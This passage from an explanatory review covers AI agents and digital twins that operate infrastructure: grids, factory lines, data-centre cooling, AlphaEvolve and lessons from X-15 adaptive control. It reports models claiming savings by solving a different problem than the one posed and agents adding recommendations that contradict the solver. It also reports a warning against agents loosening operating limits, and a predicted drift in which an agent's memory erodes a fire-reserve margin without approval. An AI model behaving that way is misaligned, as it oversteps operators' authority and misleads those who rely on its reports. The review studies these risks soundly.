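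A solver also can't detect that it has been given the wrong problem. *ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for translating requests into code, with 121 requests and expert-checked code for each. Konjicija and Peleš gave four language models the same tasks on a synthetic grid of 200 junctions. One task was to cut costs by adjusting the output of the generators. The generators were already running at the cheapest settings, so the correct answer was that no saving was possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found none. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported savings of 36.9% and 34.9% because they solved a different problem, changing which generators were switched on. Those savings came from reducing the spare capacity that grids keep running in case a generator fails.

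In another task, the models had to find the most critical single-line failures. All four identified the line from a nuclear plant, and losing that line would raise costs by 21.6%. But losing either of two other lines left the solver with no acceptable way to run the grid, which could mean a blackout. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found neither of these, and the other three found one. Konjicija and Peleš partly blame their prompt, which mentioned cost before feasibility.

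### What an agent does that an optimiser does not

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, set out a framework for agents in energy systems. They divide the work that licensed grid dispatchers now do in person into seven segments, which they call C1 to C7. Applied to the waterworks, the segments look like this:

| Segment | What the agent does | What a conventional optimiser does |
|---|---|---|
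| C1: accept a goal | Finds the regulation behind "enough for the fire brigade" | Receives the limit as a number |
| C2: assemble context | Decides to check prices, weather and repair notices | Reads a fixed set of inputs |
| C3: pose the problem | Chooses the variables, limits and objective, and what to change if nothing works | Solves the problem it receives |
| C4: combine tools | Picks a forecast, a rollout or a solver as needed | Is one of the tools |
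| C5: execute and correct | Puts valve and pump commands in a safe order and reads the response | Returns a schedule or the next setpoint |
| C6: negotiate and delegate | Asks a factory to postpone filling its own tanks | Takes demand as given |
| C7: remember | Notes that demand rises on match days and plans for it next time | Keeps the settings that engineers gave it |

The agent starts the process and calls the optimiser when it needs one. The largest change is in C3. Engineers can review an optimiser's objective and limits before they install it, test it thoroughly and then freeze it. The problem an agent solves depends on what it has read and remembered, which tools it has and what it has delegated, so engineers have nothing fixed to test in the same way.

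AgentiGrid's commands can change voltage limits and line ratings, and the program then checks the results against the changed limits in the modified copy. That is correct for a planning study of what a higher limit would allow. Zhang, Sun and colleagues warn that in operation, an agent that loosens a limit when no solution exists exceeds its authority. They would keep agents out of loops that must react within milliseconds or seconds, and use them for decisions that take minutes to days.

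They also argue that operators cannot usefully adopt the loop in parts: "Incomplete agentic is ineffective agentic." Without C1, a person must translate the goal into mathematics. Without C4, the agent can talk about the grid but can't calculate anything. Without C5, it stops at a plan, and a person has to work out the switching order. Without C7, it starts from nothing in every cycle.

This shows that each segment adds something, but the conclusion also requires that the other six be worth little without it. That is plausible for some pairs, since posing a problem is pointless if nothing can solve it. But an agent that only drafts the tank's schedule still saves the operator the work of setting up the problem. AgentiGrid does not negotiate, and its journal covers only a single search, yet it found the most expensive line failure with all four models. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report no experiment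 comparing a partial loop with a complete one, and they acknowledge that the few existing prototypes close their loop on a simulator.

Their argument also doesn't show that the agent must run unsupervised, because the framework has an advisory mode in which all seven segments run and a person approves the output of every round. On the evidence, operators have little reason to hand all seven segments to the agent at once.

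### Agents joined to factory twins

Researchers at the University of Stuttgart connected language-model agents to a physical, modular production line in a laboratory. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes a design with three layers. The agents are at the top and the machines are at the bottom. The twin, in the middle, describes the machines in text and lists the functions that the agents may call.

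For example, when a workpiece reaches a holder on a conveyor, a sensor produces an electrical signal. Software in the twin layer turns the signal into a short text message and adds it to a log. The agent responsible for that part of the line reads the message, writes a command in a fixed format, such as "read the workpiece's tag", and gives a reason for it. Another program matches the command to a machine function and calls that function. The result appears in the log as a new event, and the agent decides what to do next.

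In the first experiment, a manager agent broke a user's request into steps, and operator agents turned the steps into machine functions. The agents used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. For 88% of 50 requests, they produced a plan that ran without errors and did what the user wanted.

The second experiment tested single commands in 100 situations, some routine and others exceptions such as a missing part or a failed sensor. Xia counted a command as correct if it matched a reference answer. Xia then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on recorded events paired with the correct commands.

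| Model | Routine cases correct, before and after fine-tuning | Exceptions correct, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100%, 100% | 41%, 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87%, 94% | 50%, 97% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53%, 99% | 3%, 91% |
| Qwen2-7B | 63%, 97% | 69%, 97% |
| Mistral-7Bx8 | 34%, 61% | 19%, 9% |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 81% overall, getting every routine case right but fewer than half of the exceptions. Fine-tuning removed this difference on these cases, but it made Mistral worse at exceptions. Xia cautions that fine-tuning changes how a model responds to every input and recommends it only when engineers know what inputs to expect, but exceptions are the hardest inputs to anticipate.

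In one of the wrong answers, the model responded to a conveyor that failed to move forward by ordering it to run in reverse, to clear a possible jam. The reference answer was to alert a supervisor, but the model's reasoning still scored 3 out of 5 for plausibility. A technician might have tried the same thing, but only after looking at the conveyor.

People monitored the laboratory line throughout, and Xia regards the systems as assistants that leave the final decision to the user. In *LLM experiments with simulation*, Xia, Dittler and colleagues (2024) also tested agents on a simulator alone, using four agents to observe, reason, decide and summarise. The agents had to mix light, normal and heavy balls evenly in a container by choosing the order in which to add them and how often to shake. They tried several settings and reported a sequence to the user. The paper is a proof of concept and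 gives no success rate, but it shows how an agent can experiment on a twin without risking the plant.

### Agents on simulated power grids

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) uses five agents to repair violations on a power grid, such as an overloaded line or a voltage outside its range. The first reads the grid's layout and lists the violations. The planner, which is the language model under test, proposes a set of actions. It has instructions to try switches first, then batteries, and to cut customers' demand only as a last resort. An executor applies the actions to a copy of the grid. A validator recalculates the power flows, and if the plan has not helped, it restores the copy to its earlier state and the planner proposes a new plan. The last agent writes a summary, which can later serve as training data.

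The tests used three standard networks, the largest with 69 junctions, and scenarios with up to 29 simultaneous violations. Four of the six language models resolved every scenario, while gemini-2.5-flash-lite resolved 63% and gpt-4.1-nano resolved 44%. The fastest model took less than 6 seconds on average, and the two largest took over 16. The weakest model almost never cut demand, which may explain some of its failures.

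These results are weaker evidence about operating a grid. The planner could place a battery at a junction of its choice, which a real operator could rarely do during an emergency. Zhang, Saber and colleagues also compared language models only with one another and left the comparison with conventional optimisers to future work, so it is unclear whether existing software could do everything the agent does, and do it better.

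Real transmission grids are also much larger. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026) surveyed five grid agents, including Grid-Agent, and found no test on more than 300 junctions. They used an early version of AgentiGrid to build a generic agent from the parts these systems share. They planned 480 runs, ten for each combination of two language models, six tasks and four network sizes from 100 to 100,000 junctions.

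The tasks differ in how many operations the agent must perform in sequence. In the easiest, the agent finds every junction that could supply a new 100 MW load. In the second, it checks whether a new generator at each junction could supply enough reactive power. In the third, it adds a load and tests each nearby failure on its own. In the sixth, it tests pairs of failures and must also propose remedies.

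| Task | Model | 100 junctions | 1,000 junctions | 10,000 and 100,000 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | No results |
| 1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | No results |
| 2 | Both | 10 of 10 each | 10 of 10 each | No results |
| 3 to 6 | Both | No results | No results | No results |

The failures on large networks came from the software around the language model. This software copied the whole network for every candidate and listed every element in the prompt, which eventually became too long for the model. A later version of AgentiGrid can respond to the first two tasks on a network of 10,000 junctions, so the limit on network size is already rising.

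The models failed the harder tasks for a different reason. On the third task, GPT-5.4 used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens working out what counted as a failure and exploring the grid, but never sent a failure to the solver. In one attempt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got as far as listing the failures to test. Tsybina and colleagues conclude that the agent needs many more ready-made functions and definitions, because a function that tests a failure does not provide a way to fix it.

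The surrounding software also contributed to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten failures on the easiest task, five on each network size. The model left out part of the load, then submitted a corrected request. The software treated this as a repeat of the earlier request and returned the saved, wrong results. Both models also added unrequested recommendations that did not agree with the solver's numbers, even when the solver had worked correctly.

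*OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) uses about 4,000 runs on simulated buildings to study how such errors spread. A coordinating agent plans the work and assigns it to 11 specialist agents, which share 72 tools. In one example, a manager asks what would happen if a building had more efficient cooling and a larger battery. The agents simulate the building before and after the upgrade and find that the daily cost rises by 19.5%, because the battery charges on a fixed schedule and draws more power from the grid.

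Across the runs, 50.0% scored above 70% for accuracy, 46.1% below 30%, and only 3.8% in between. If the coordinator's plan was right, the later steps usually were too. If it chose a wrong tool early, the later steps built on the mistake. The models were small, from 1.7 billion parameters up to GPT-4o-mini, so stronger models would probably fail less often. The system's design also mattered, as the share of correct tools rose from 22% to 69% when the coordinator chose tools before reading their detailed instructions.

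### A model that writes the command itself

All these designs give the language model a set of functions or a solver. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems*, trained a language model at the University of Illinois to write the numbers in the command directly.

A world model predicts the level that a pump command will produce. The Illinois model answers the inverse question: if the tank is at 3.0 m and should be at 4.2 m, how long should the pump run? In symbols, it looks for the action x that minimises

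|S(z, x) − y*|

where z is the plant's present state, S(z, x) is its response and y* is the target. An optimiser would search for x by trying many values in a simulator. The Illinois model writes one answer, without a search or a second attempt, and the answer becomes the command.

Lee and colleagues started with OLMo 3, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They collected 10,000 operating records from each of three plants (a simulated nuclear reactor, a simulated steam turbine and a small physical generator) and used 8,000 from each for training. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, added a written explanation to every record. They trained a single model on all three plants and kept its parameters fixed afterward.

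| Plant | What the model commands | Test | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated reactor | A change in reactivity, which speeds up or slows the chain reaction, and how long the change takes | 4,500 targets from 20 to 240 MW | 0.75 MW |
| Simulated turbine | Fuel and water flows | 1,200 targets from 60 to 218.4 MW | 0.49 MW |
| Physical generator | Pump drive | First request at each of 91 target settings, from 0.05 to 12 mW | 0.62 mW |

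The last row is in milliwatts, each a billionth of a megawatt. The generator is a small loop in which a 12-volt pump pushes water through a tiny turbine, and its highest target is less power than an ordinary indicator light uses. Its errors were also much larger relative to the target, with a median of 16.4% on these first requests. On the simulated reactor, 98.6% of results were within 5% of the target.

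However, the simulated tests were fairly easy. Every reactor run started at 250 MW, and the answers were scored with the same simulators that produced the training records. Lee and colleagues left out turbine targets above 218.4 MW, where 39 of 50 commands fell outside the simulator's valid range. They attribute this to the simulator, not the plant, but the test still stops just short of the hardest region.

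On the generator, the model handled 455 consecutive requests over 53.6 minutes, with five requests at each target setting. Each cycle took about 7 seconds, most of which the model spent writing its answer. The error averaged 0.41 mW over the run. The average fell from 0.62 mW on the first request at a setting to 0.35 mW on the fifth because each prompt contained a new measurement, not because the model was learning. All 75 times the model changed its command after an error above 0.1 mW, the change was in the right direction. But at 30 of the 91 settings it never changed the command, and the error at those settings stayed between 0.33 and 0.44 mW. A second model, based on IBM's Granite, had a lower average error of 0.21 mW over 455 requests.

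Here a language model operated physical equipment in a closed loop, but the plant had only one pump to control, and the model ran it in normal conditions for about an hour at a time. Lee and colleagues say that faults, emergencies and long-term reliability need further tests. They compared the joint model with language models trained on one plant each, but not with a conventional controller. Proportional-integral-derivative control suits a single pump with a single measured output, and it would not need to pause for 7 seconds to write text. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can do the job, but gives no reason to prefer one to a conventional controller.

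It is also evidence that a partial loop can be useful. The model receives a target and issues commands, but it does not pose problems, choose tools, negotiate or keep a memory, none of which this simple task required.

### What the explanations were worth

The Illinois model writes an explanation before each command, so that an operator could review it first. In all 1,200 turbine responses and all 455 generator responses, the explanation named the command the model then issued. In its reactor explanations, the model predicted the final fuel temperature with an average error of 0.39 °C, measured against a simulation of the same command. An operator with an independent simulator could compare its result with the model's prediction and investigate if they disagreed.

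Other parts were less informative. The generator explanations described voltages and currents as measured values, although the model wrote the explanations before the pump had moved, and they rarely mentioned the plant's current state. The reactor explanations named the same physical mechanisms from one request to the next. All 4,500 responses ended with the same assessment, because the training records did too. Lee and colleagues have not yet tested whether the explanations reflect how the model arrives at its commands, or whether they help operators.

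About 1.4% of the reactor commands, or some 63 of the 4,500, missed their target by more than 5%. Each came with the same closing assessment as the accurate commands, so the assessment gave no warning of the error.

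## How does such a system improve itself, and what can it learn wrongly?

The Illinois model stayed the same throughout its tests. The self-improving twins that Su and colleagues describe would change during use, in any of four ways. Engineers can inspect some of these changes much more easily than others.

| What changes | Example at the tank | What an engineer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| The twin's parameters | The pump's assumed flow drops from 360 to 340 m³ per hour as it wears | A few numbers with a physical meaning |
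| The control policy | A neural network starts filling the tank earlier in the evening | Mainly its behaviour, because the weights have no obvious meaning |
| The memory | An agent saves a note that demand rises on match days | Readable notes, whose effect on later decisions is hard to predict |
| The code | A language model adds a term for leakage to the level rule | Readable code |

### Recalibration, retraining and memory

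To recalibrate a twin, software compares its predictions with measurements and adjusts the parameters, but not the equations, until the two agree. San and colleagues see continuous recalibration as a way to keep models reliable as a plant ages, but it can also hide a fault. In the earlier example, a burst pipe drained 30 m³ per hour from the tank. If the twin responds by raising its estimate of the town's demand from 300 to 330 m³ per hour, its predictions become accurate again. An alarm based on prediction errors then stops even though the pipe is still leaking.

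Language models can also recalibrate a twin. In *Automatically Learning Hybrid Digital Twins of Dynamical Systems*, Holt, Liu and van der Schaar (2024) had a language model write equations for an epidemic from data that included no lockdown, then adapt the equations to a lockdown. The language model changed one parameter, and the equations then reproduced the lockdown's effect. The other data-driven methods in the comparison would have needed data from the lockdown first. The epidemic was simulated, so the test shows only that the method can work when the original equations are nearly right.

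Retraining a control policy adjusts the weights of the network that turns the plant's state into a command. The training algorithm uses records of past situations to make the network either favour commands that led to good results or match commands that people have marked as correct. Xia fine-tuned the models for the Stuttgart production line on commands marked as correct. Mistral got better at routine cases and worse at exceptions, but its average performance across all cases rose.

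An agent with a memory saves notes or records, retrieves the relevant ones later and adds them to its prompt. Its weights stay the same, but its behaviour can change after a single new entry. The patient simulator that Amad and colleagues built became more accurate by retrieving records of the first people treated with a new drug. Saved answers can also preserve a mistake, as they did in the grid tests by Tsybina and colleagues.

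### Rewriting the twin's equations

Holt and colleagues' program, HDTwinGen, can change the equations themselves. An engineer describes the system's variables, how to measure accuracy and any known science. A language model then writes a simulator in Python, using equations for the parts it can describe and, if the engineer allows, neural networks for the rest.

A standard optimiser fits the numbers in this program to training data, and the software measures the error for each variable on separate validation data. Another language-model agent reads the results, compares the best programs so far and suggests changes in plain words, such as removing a parameter or replacing a straight-line relationship with a curved one. The cycle repeats for a set number of rounds, and the software keeps the program with the lowest validation error.

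Holt and colleagues tested HDTwinGen on six systems from medicine, ecology and epidemiology, most of them simulated. The mean squared errors on three of these systems show how much each step contributed. The last row gives the errors for a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, trained directly on the data.

| | Lung tumours, untreated | Lung tumours, chemotherapy and radiotherapy | Covid-19 |
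|---|---|---|---|
| First program, with the language model's own numbers | 5,450 | 5,810 | 2,310 |
| First program, with fitted numbers | 216 | 6.08 | 7.88 |
| HDTwinGen's final program | 4.41 | 0.131 | 1.72 |
| Transformer | 7.48 | 0.216 | 0.309 |

The language model's first guesses at the numbers in its equations were useless, and most of the improvement came from ordinary fitting. Rewriting the equations then reduced the error much further. HDTwinGen had the lowest average error on five of the six systems, but the transformer had a lower error on Covid-19. HDTwinGen's results varied so much between runs that its lead on untreated tumours may be due to chance.

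HDTwinGen's advantage was clearer in a separate test on treated tumours. When the states differed from those in training, its error rose about tenfold, from 0.009 to 0.085, while the transformer's rose from 0.026 to 11,900. This matters for a plant because its records contain few emergencies. But the method depends on a good description from an expert and on how well the language model's training covered the field. Holt and colleagues did not test it on infrastructure.

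### Rewriting a scheduler at Google

Google has used a similar cycle on working infrastructure. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a coding agent in which language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. One of its products is a rule for Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, it can't take another job, and engineers call the idle processors stranded. The rule scores each machine that could take a job:

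score = −(c + m + m ÷ c + c ÷ m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.5, so it scores −3.0. A machine with 4 cores and 80 GB free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, so it scores −5.8. The rule ranks the machine with 16 GB higher because the job would use equal shares of its free processor capacity and memory.

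According to the system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, Google's engineers scored candidate rules in a simulator that used historical snapshots of jobs and machines across the company. They then tested the chosen rule on recent data not used in the search, found that it beat the existing rule, and installed it everywhere. Later measurements agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year.

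AlphaEvolve proposed the code, and people decided to use it. The engineers write that they "rolled out" the rule but don't name who approved it. They preferred it to a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, partly because it performed better and partly because they could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

This is the strongest evidence that AI-written code can improve infrastructure, but the task was unusually well suited to it. A job's needs probably depend little on which machine runs it, so old records remain a fair test of a new rule. The rule also ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad rule would waste capacity but couldn't put a job on a machine without room for it.

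Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has since helped a neural network find workable solutions to the optimal power flow problem, a power-grid calculation, in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. Operators would still need another method for the remaining cases. Google Cloud now describes a process in which customers supply a starting program and a scoring function, then deploy the result themselves. If a waterworks scored programs only on electricity cost, the score would not penalize programs that used up the water reserved for firefighting.

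### Why a system's own data can mislead it

All four kinds of change depend on data, and a plant's records show only how it responded to the commands it received. New parameters can therefore fit every measurement and still be wrong. Suppose the tank has no flow meters, so the twin has to estimate both the pump's efficiency, a, and the town's demand, d, from the level alone. If u is the commanded flow, then

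net inflow = a × u − d

With the pump running at u = 360 m³ per hour, the level rises by 0.6 m per hour, so the net inflow is 60 m³ per hour. A healthy pump (a = 1) and a demand of 300 m³ per hour would explain this. A worn pump (a = 0.9) delivers only 324, which gives the same net inflow if demand is 264. Any other pair with d = 360a − 60 fits too. A longer record makes the estimate of net inflow more precise, but it can't separate a from d while u stays the same. Engineers say that a and d are not identifiable from such data.

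The two explanations give different predictions once the pump stops. With a demand of 300 the level falls by 3.0 m per hour, and with 264 it falls by 2.64 m. Suppose the pump is healthy and demand is 300, but the twin has learned the values for a worn pump and a demand of 264. At noon, with the tank at 3.0 m, it evaluates a schedule that runs the pump for two hours and stops it for the third. It correctly predicts 3.6 m at one o'clock and 4.2 m at two. For three o'clock it predicts 1.56 m, just above the fire reserve of 1.5 m, so it accepts the schedule, but the real level will be 1.2 m.

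A normal log includes hours with the pump off, but these may follow a pattern. If the controller always stops the pump at night, the log reveals demand at night but not at noon. Very good control can be even more misleading. Suppose a variable-speed pump matches demand so closely that the level stays at 3.0 m all day. The log then shows the flow changing between 200 and 400 m³ per hour at a constant level, and a network trained on it may learn that pumping has no effect on the level.

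The system's choices also determine which of its errors it will discover. The planner is likely to choose a schedule that the model overrates, and the next measurements then expose the error, perhaps after the tank has nearly run dry. But the planner avoids schedules that the model underrates, so it never collects the data that would correct those mistakes.

### Lessons from adaptive control

Engineers faced related problems decades ago in adaptive control, the design of controllers that adjust their own parameters during operation. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from the lower atmosphere to the edge of space. In the thin air at high altitude, the aircraft's control surfaces have little effect, so the controller needs a high gain, meaning it responds strongly to each error. The same gain would be far too high in the denser air lower down. The third X-15 had an adaptive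 system, the MH-96, that adjusted the gain automatically.

On 15 November 1967 this aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only fatal aerospace accident involving a crewed vehicle with adaptive flight control. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr), a motor in a wing-mounted experiment began to arc a minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams's instruments and controls were unreliable, and the aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin.

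The aircraft came out of the spin in a steep dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, swinging the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. After another 17 seconds, the aircraft started to break up under the resulting loads. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate at or near its maximum gain. Adams was supposed to disengage the system when he switched to manual control, but apparently forgot under an extreme workload.

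The electrical fault started the accident, and Barshi and colleagues think ground control could very likely have saved the aircraft by aborting the mission early, so the accident is weak evidence against adaptation in general. It does show that a known flaw in an adaptive system, harmless on earlier flights, can become fatal in combination with other faults. A twin might also miss such combinations. *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* (NASA, 2015) reports that investigators explained the oscillation with a classical mathematical technique, and that one of them, Jeb Orr, said designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

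According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, "sobering lessons" about the trade-off between performance and stability led the field to concentrate on stable designs. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that these proofs unrealistically assumed engineers would know part of the plant's structure exactly. Every real plant has fast responses that its model leaves out. At a waterworks, one of these might be the pressure wave that a sudden pump start sends down a pipe.

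The controllers they studied adjust a parameter by multiplying the output error by another signal in the control loop and adding up the products over time:

parameter change = running total of (signal × error)

If the signal and the error oscillate at the same frequency and in step, their product is never negative, so the total keeps growing. For a signal of amplitude c and an error of amplitude e, the total after t seconds is about ½ × c × e × t. With c = 1 and e = 0.01, it reaches 5 after 1,000 seconds. The controller's gain can grow this way until its commands set off the fast responses missing from the model, and the plant becomes unstable. A small, persistent disturbance can start the process, and Rohrs and colleagues give the hum of mains electricity as an example.

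They concluded that engineers could not safely use the algorithms as published, but they also wanted to know how the adaptive systems already in use differed from the theory. Their proof applies to particular update rules, and not directly to neural networks or language models. But the underlying problem is more general, because a system that can adjust only the pump's efficiency and the town's demand will use them to account for every error, including one caused by a faulty level sensor.

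### Experiments, limits and offline retraining

One reply is to vary the input enough, and for long enough, that only the correct parameters fit the data. Engineers call this persistent excitation. At the tank, it means changing the pump's flow on purpose. If the flow changes by Δu for t hours, the predictions for the healthy pump and the worn pump differ by

0.1 × Δu × t ÷ 100 m²

Stopping the pump for ten minutes separates them by 6 cm, which is no more than the gap between prediction and sensor reading in the earlier example. Stopping it for half an hour separates them by 18 cm, but could lower the town's stored water by up to 1.5 m. Reducing the flow by 60 m³ per hour for an hour is gentler and also separates them by 6 cm, but a 2% change in demand during that hour could cancel the difference. On a power grid or a reactor, a test large enough to be informative might cause the emergency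 engineers want to avoid. At the tank, a flow meter on the outlet would be better.

Rohrs and colleagues agree that excitation can help, but warn that even with it, a controller may still tolerate only extremely small modelling errors. The kind of excitation also matters, because the oscillating inputs that made their controllers unstable already passed the usual test for sufficient excitation. Engineers therefore need inputs that vary mostly slowly, in the range where the model is accurate.

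Another reply is to limit how far the system can adapt. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, use a method called projection, which keeps each parameter within limits that engineers set in advance. They prove that this protects against unmodelled dynamics for linear plants in which every part of the state can be measured. At the tank, engineers might know from the pump's age that its efficiency is between 0.9 and 1. Both explanations fall within those limits, so projection can't rule either out. But the limits do put demand between 264 and 300 m³ per hour. A cautious planner can assume 300, and would then reject the schedule that breaks the fire reserve without needing an experiment.

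NASA chose a limited form of adaptation for its Space Launch System rocket. A conventional controller with fixed gains does most of the steering. A simple adaptive addition strengthens the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013 NASA tested this on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's flight. Adaptation may also improve safety. According to a review of reusable launch vehicles from 1990 to 2002 that NASA cites, better guidance and control might have mitigated over 40% of the failures that began with some other malfunction.

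A more cautious approach is to retrain offline. The running version stays fixed while engineers use its records to train a new one, test that version on data not used in training, and decide whether to install it. They keep the old version in case they need it. This prevents a runaway update during operation, but it doesn't correct misleading data. If the tank's twin has the wrong demand, a new pump policy trained and tested in that twin will pass for the same reason the bad schedule did. The test needs evidence from outside the twin, such as flow meter readings or a short trial on the real pump.

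### Practice that nobody approved

An agent can still change through its memory when its model's weights are frozen. In their A-CPES framework, Zhang, Sun and colleagues predict that memory will gradually turn into unapproved operating practice without ever raising an alarm.

Suppose the waterworks normally refills its tank at 2.0 m, to keep a margin above the 1.5 m fire reserve. On a warm evening the agent lets the level fall to 1.9 m to wait for cheaper electricity. Nothing goes wrong, so it saves a note that 1.9 m was enough. A week later it retrieves the note, treats 1.9 m as normal and goes down to 1.8 m. By the end of the summer it regularly refills at 1.6 m. No command has broken a limit, but the margin has shrunk from 50 cm to 10 cm without any operator deciding to reduce it.

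Zhang, Sun and colleagues present this as a prediction for others to test. The prediction is plausible because people drift in the same way. NASA's review found that after several years of flights, engineers had come to treat the X-15 as operational rather than experimental, and added equipment without fully understanding how it might interact with the rest of the aircraft.

To trace such drift, Zhang, Sun and colleagues propose recording the inputs, retrieved notes, model version and random seed behind each decision. Engineers could then find out afterwards why the agent refilled at 1.6 m. To prevent the drift, someone would also have to review the notes before the agent could rely on them, which would be slower and remove some of the benefit of having a memory.

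### Why a test does not cover the next version

The framework also predicts that an agent will earn its autonomy in normal conditions but need it in rare ones. With one hour of emergency a year, an agent that fails in every emergency still succeeds 99.99% of the time. Zhang, Sun and colleagues would therefore base any increase in autonomy on performance in rare conditions, not on accumulated hours. The experiment that started the X-15 accident had also flown on the aircraft before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes, where its motor didn't arc.

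Engineers can stage rare conditions in a simulator, but the results apply only to the version they tested. Zhang, Sun and colleagues would repeat the validation whenever the agent's memory or set of tools changes, because the changed agent is no longer the one that passed. Operating time alone provides little evidence about a system that changes often. If a system runs for n independent hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than roughly 3 ÷ n times per hour. After 3,000 hours without a failure, that limit is about one failure per 1,000 hours. If the system updates itself every night, each version runs for only 24 hours, and even with no failures the limit is about one every eight hours.

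The earlier version's record is still some evidence about the new version if the two are similar, but engineers need separate evidence of that similarity. A small change in code or memory can greatly affect behaviour, and an average score can hide that effect, as it would have for Mistral.

Engineers can sometimes certify a limit that applies to every version instead. Borg, for example, checks that a machine has room for a job no matter which rule ranks the machines. At the tank, the waterworks could let the twin move only the upper setpoint, between 3.0 m and 4.3 m, while the local controller always starts the pump at 2.0 m. A later version that got demand wrong might then buy electricity at the wrong time, but it couldn't use up the fire reserve as long as the pump worked, the town drew less than the pump delivered, and no version could change the limits.

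## Where do AI systems already run infrastructure without an operator?

AI controllers already adjust some working equipment without anyone approving each command. The best-documented examples run cooling systems and part of a chemical plant, and each handles a single task that people defined beforehand. Language-model agents that decide for themselves which problems to solve do not yet control power grids without such approval. In telecommunications, the evidence is strongest for agents that only read data and diagnose faults.

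### Google's data centres

Google has let an AI system send cooling settings directly to the equipment in its data centres, which need constant cooling because their servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. The system only recommended settings when Google introduced it in 2016, and operators checked and applied them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned from the recommendations but found that applying them took too much work, and Google then let the system apply them itself.

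Every five minutes, the software collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect the temperature and future energy use, which makes them a narrow kind of world model. The software rejects combinations that would break a safety limit or whose predicted effects are too uncertain, then picks the most efficient of the rest. The data centre's control system checks this choice against its own limits before applying it.

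If the AI breaks a limit, the system switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators supervise the AI but don't approve each command. They can end AI control at any time, and the site's ordinary control rules then take over. Google also kept the AI within a narrow range of operating conditions, even though this reduced the savings.

Google reports that energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its earlier level when automatic control began, and about 30% below it nine months later. Google attributes the improvement to the growing amount of training data. But the baseline is past performance, so other changes over those months, such as new equipment, could explain part of the improvement. An older Google figure, a cut of up to 40%, dates from 2016, when the system only made recommendations. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that people still cite that figure,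 and warns that reported savings may not reliably predict what another site would save.

Gamble and Gao described the system as it was in 2018, so their account doesn't establish how Google cools its data centres today.

### A cooling controller that learns while it runs

DeepMind, Google and Trane, a company that supplies building management systems, later tested a similar controller at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the controller in detail. Every five minutes, it sampled about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. Several neural networks then predicted the energy use for each combination, along with 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits.

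The controller treated disagreement among the networks as a measure of uncertainty. It rejected a combination if, for any of the limited quantities,

average prediction + α × spread of predictions > limit

Here α sets how cautious the controller is. From the remaining combinations, it normally picked the one with the lowest energy use, again after adding α times the spread. Suppose chilled water has to stay at or below 8.0 °C, α is 1, and the networks make these predictions:

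| Settings | Water temperature | Power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.6 ± 0.2 °C | 500 ± 10 kW | Chosen, with a cautious estimate of 510 kW |
| B | 7.4 ± 0.9 °C | 470 ± 20 kW | Rejected, because the cautious estimate is 8.3 °C |
| C | 7.5 ± 0.3 °C | 490 ± 40 kW | Allowed, but the cautious estimate is 530 kW |

Without the allowance for uncertainty, the controller would have chosen B. The allowance counteracts a planner's tendency to pick plans that its model overrates.

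Some of the time, the controller explored instead, favouring combinations with more uncertain predictions. It was then more likely to try C than A, but it still excluded B. This gave it data about settings that its networks might underrate. The software retrained the networks daily on all the data collected so far.

The older records were poor training data because the conventional controller followed fixed rules and kept repeating the same settings. Networks trained on these records could predict energy use well without using the settings. Luo and colleagues detected this by changing one input at a time, for example raising or lowering the chiller's target temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the predicted effect with the one they expected. They then favoured data from the AI's own operation, although this added only about 300 records a day.

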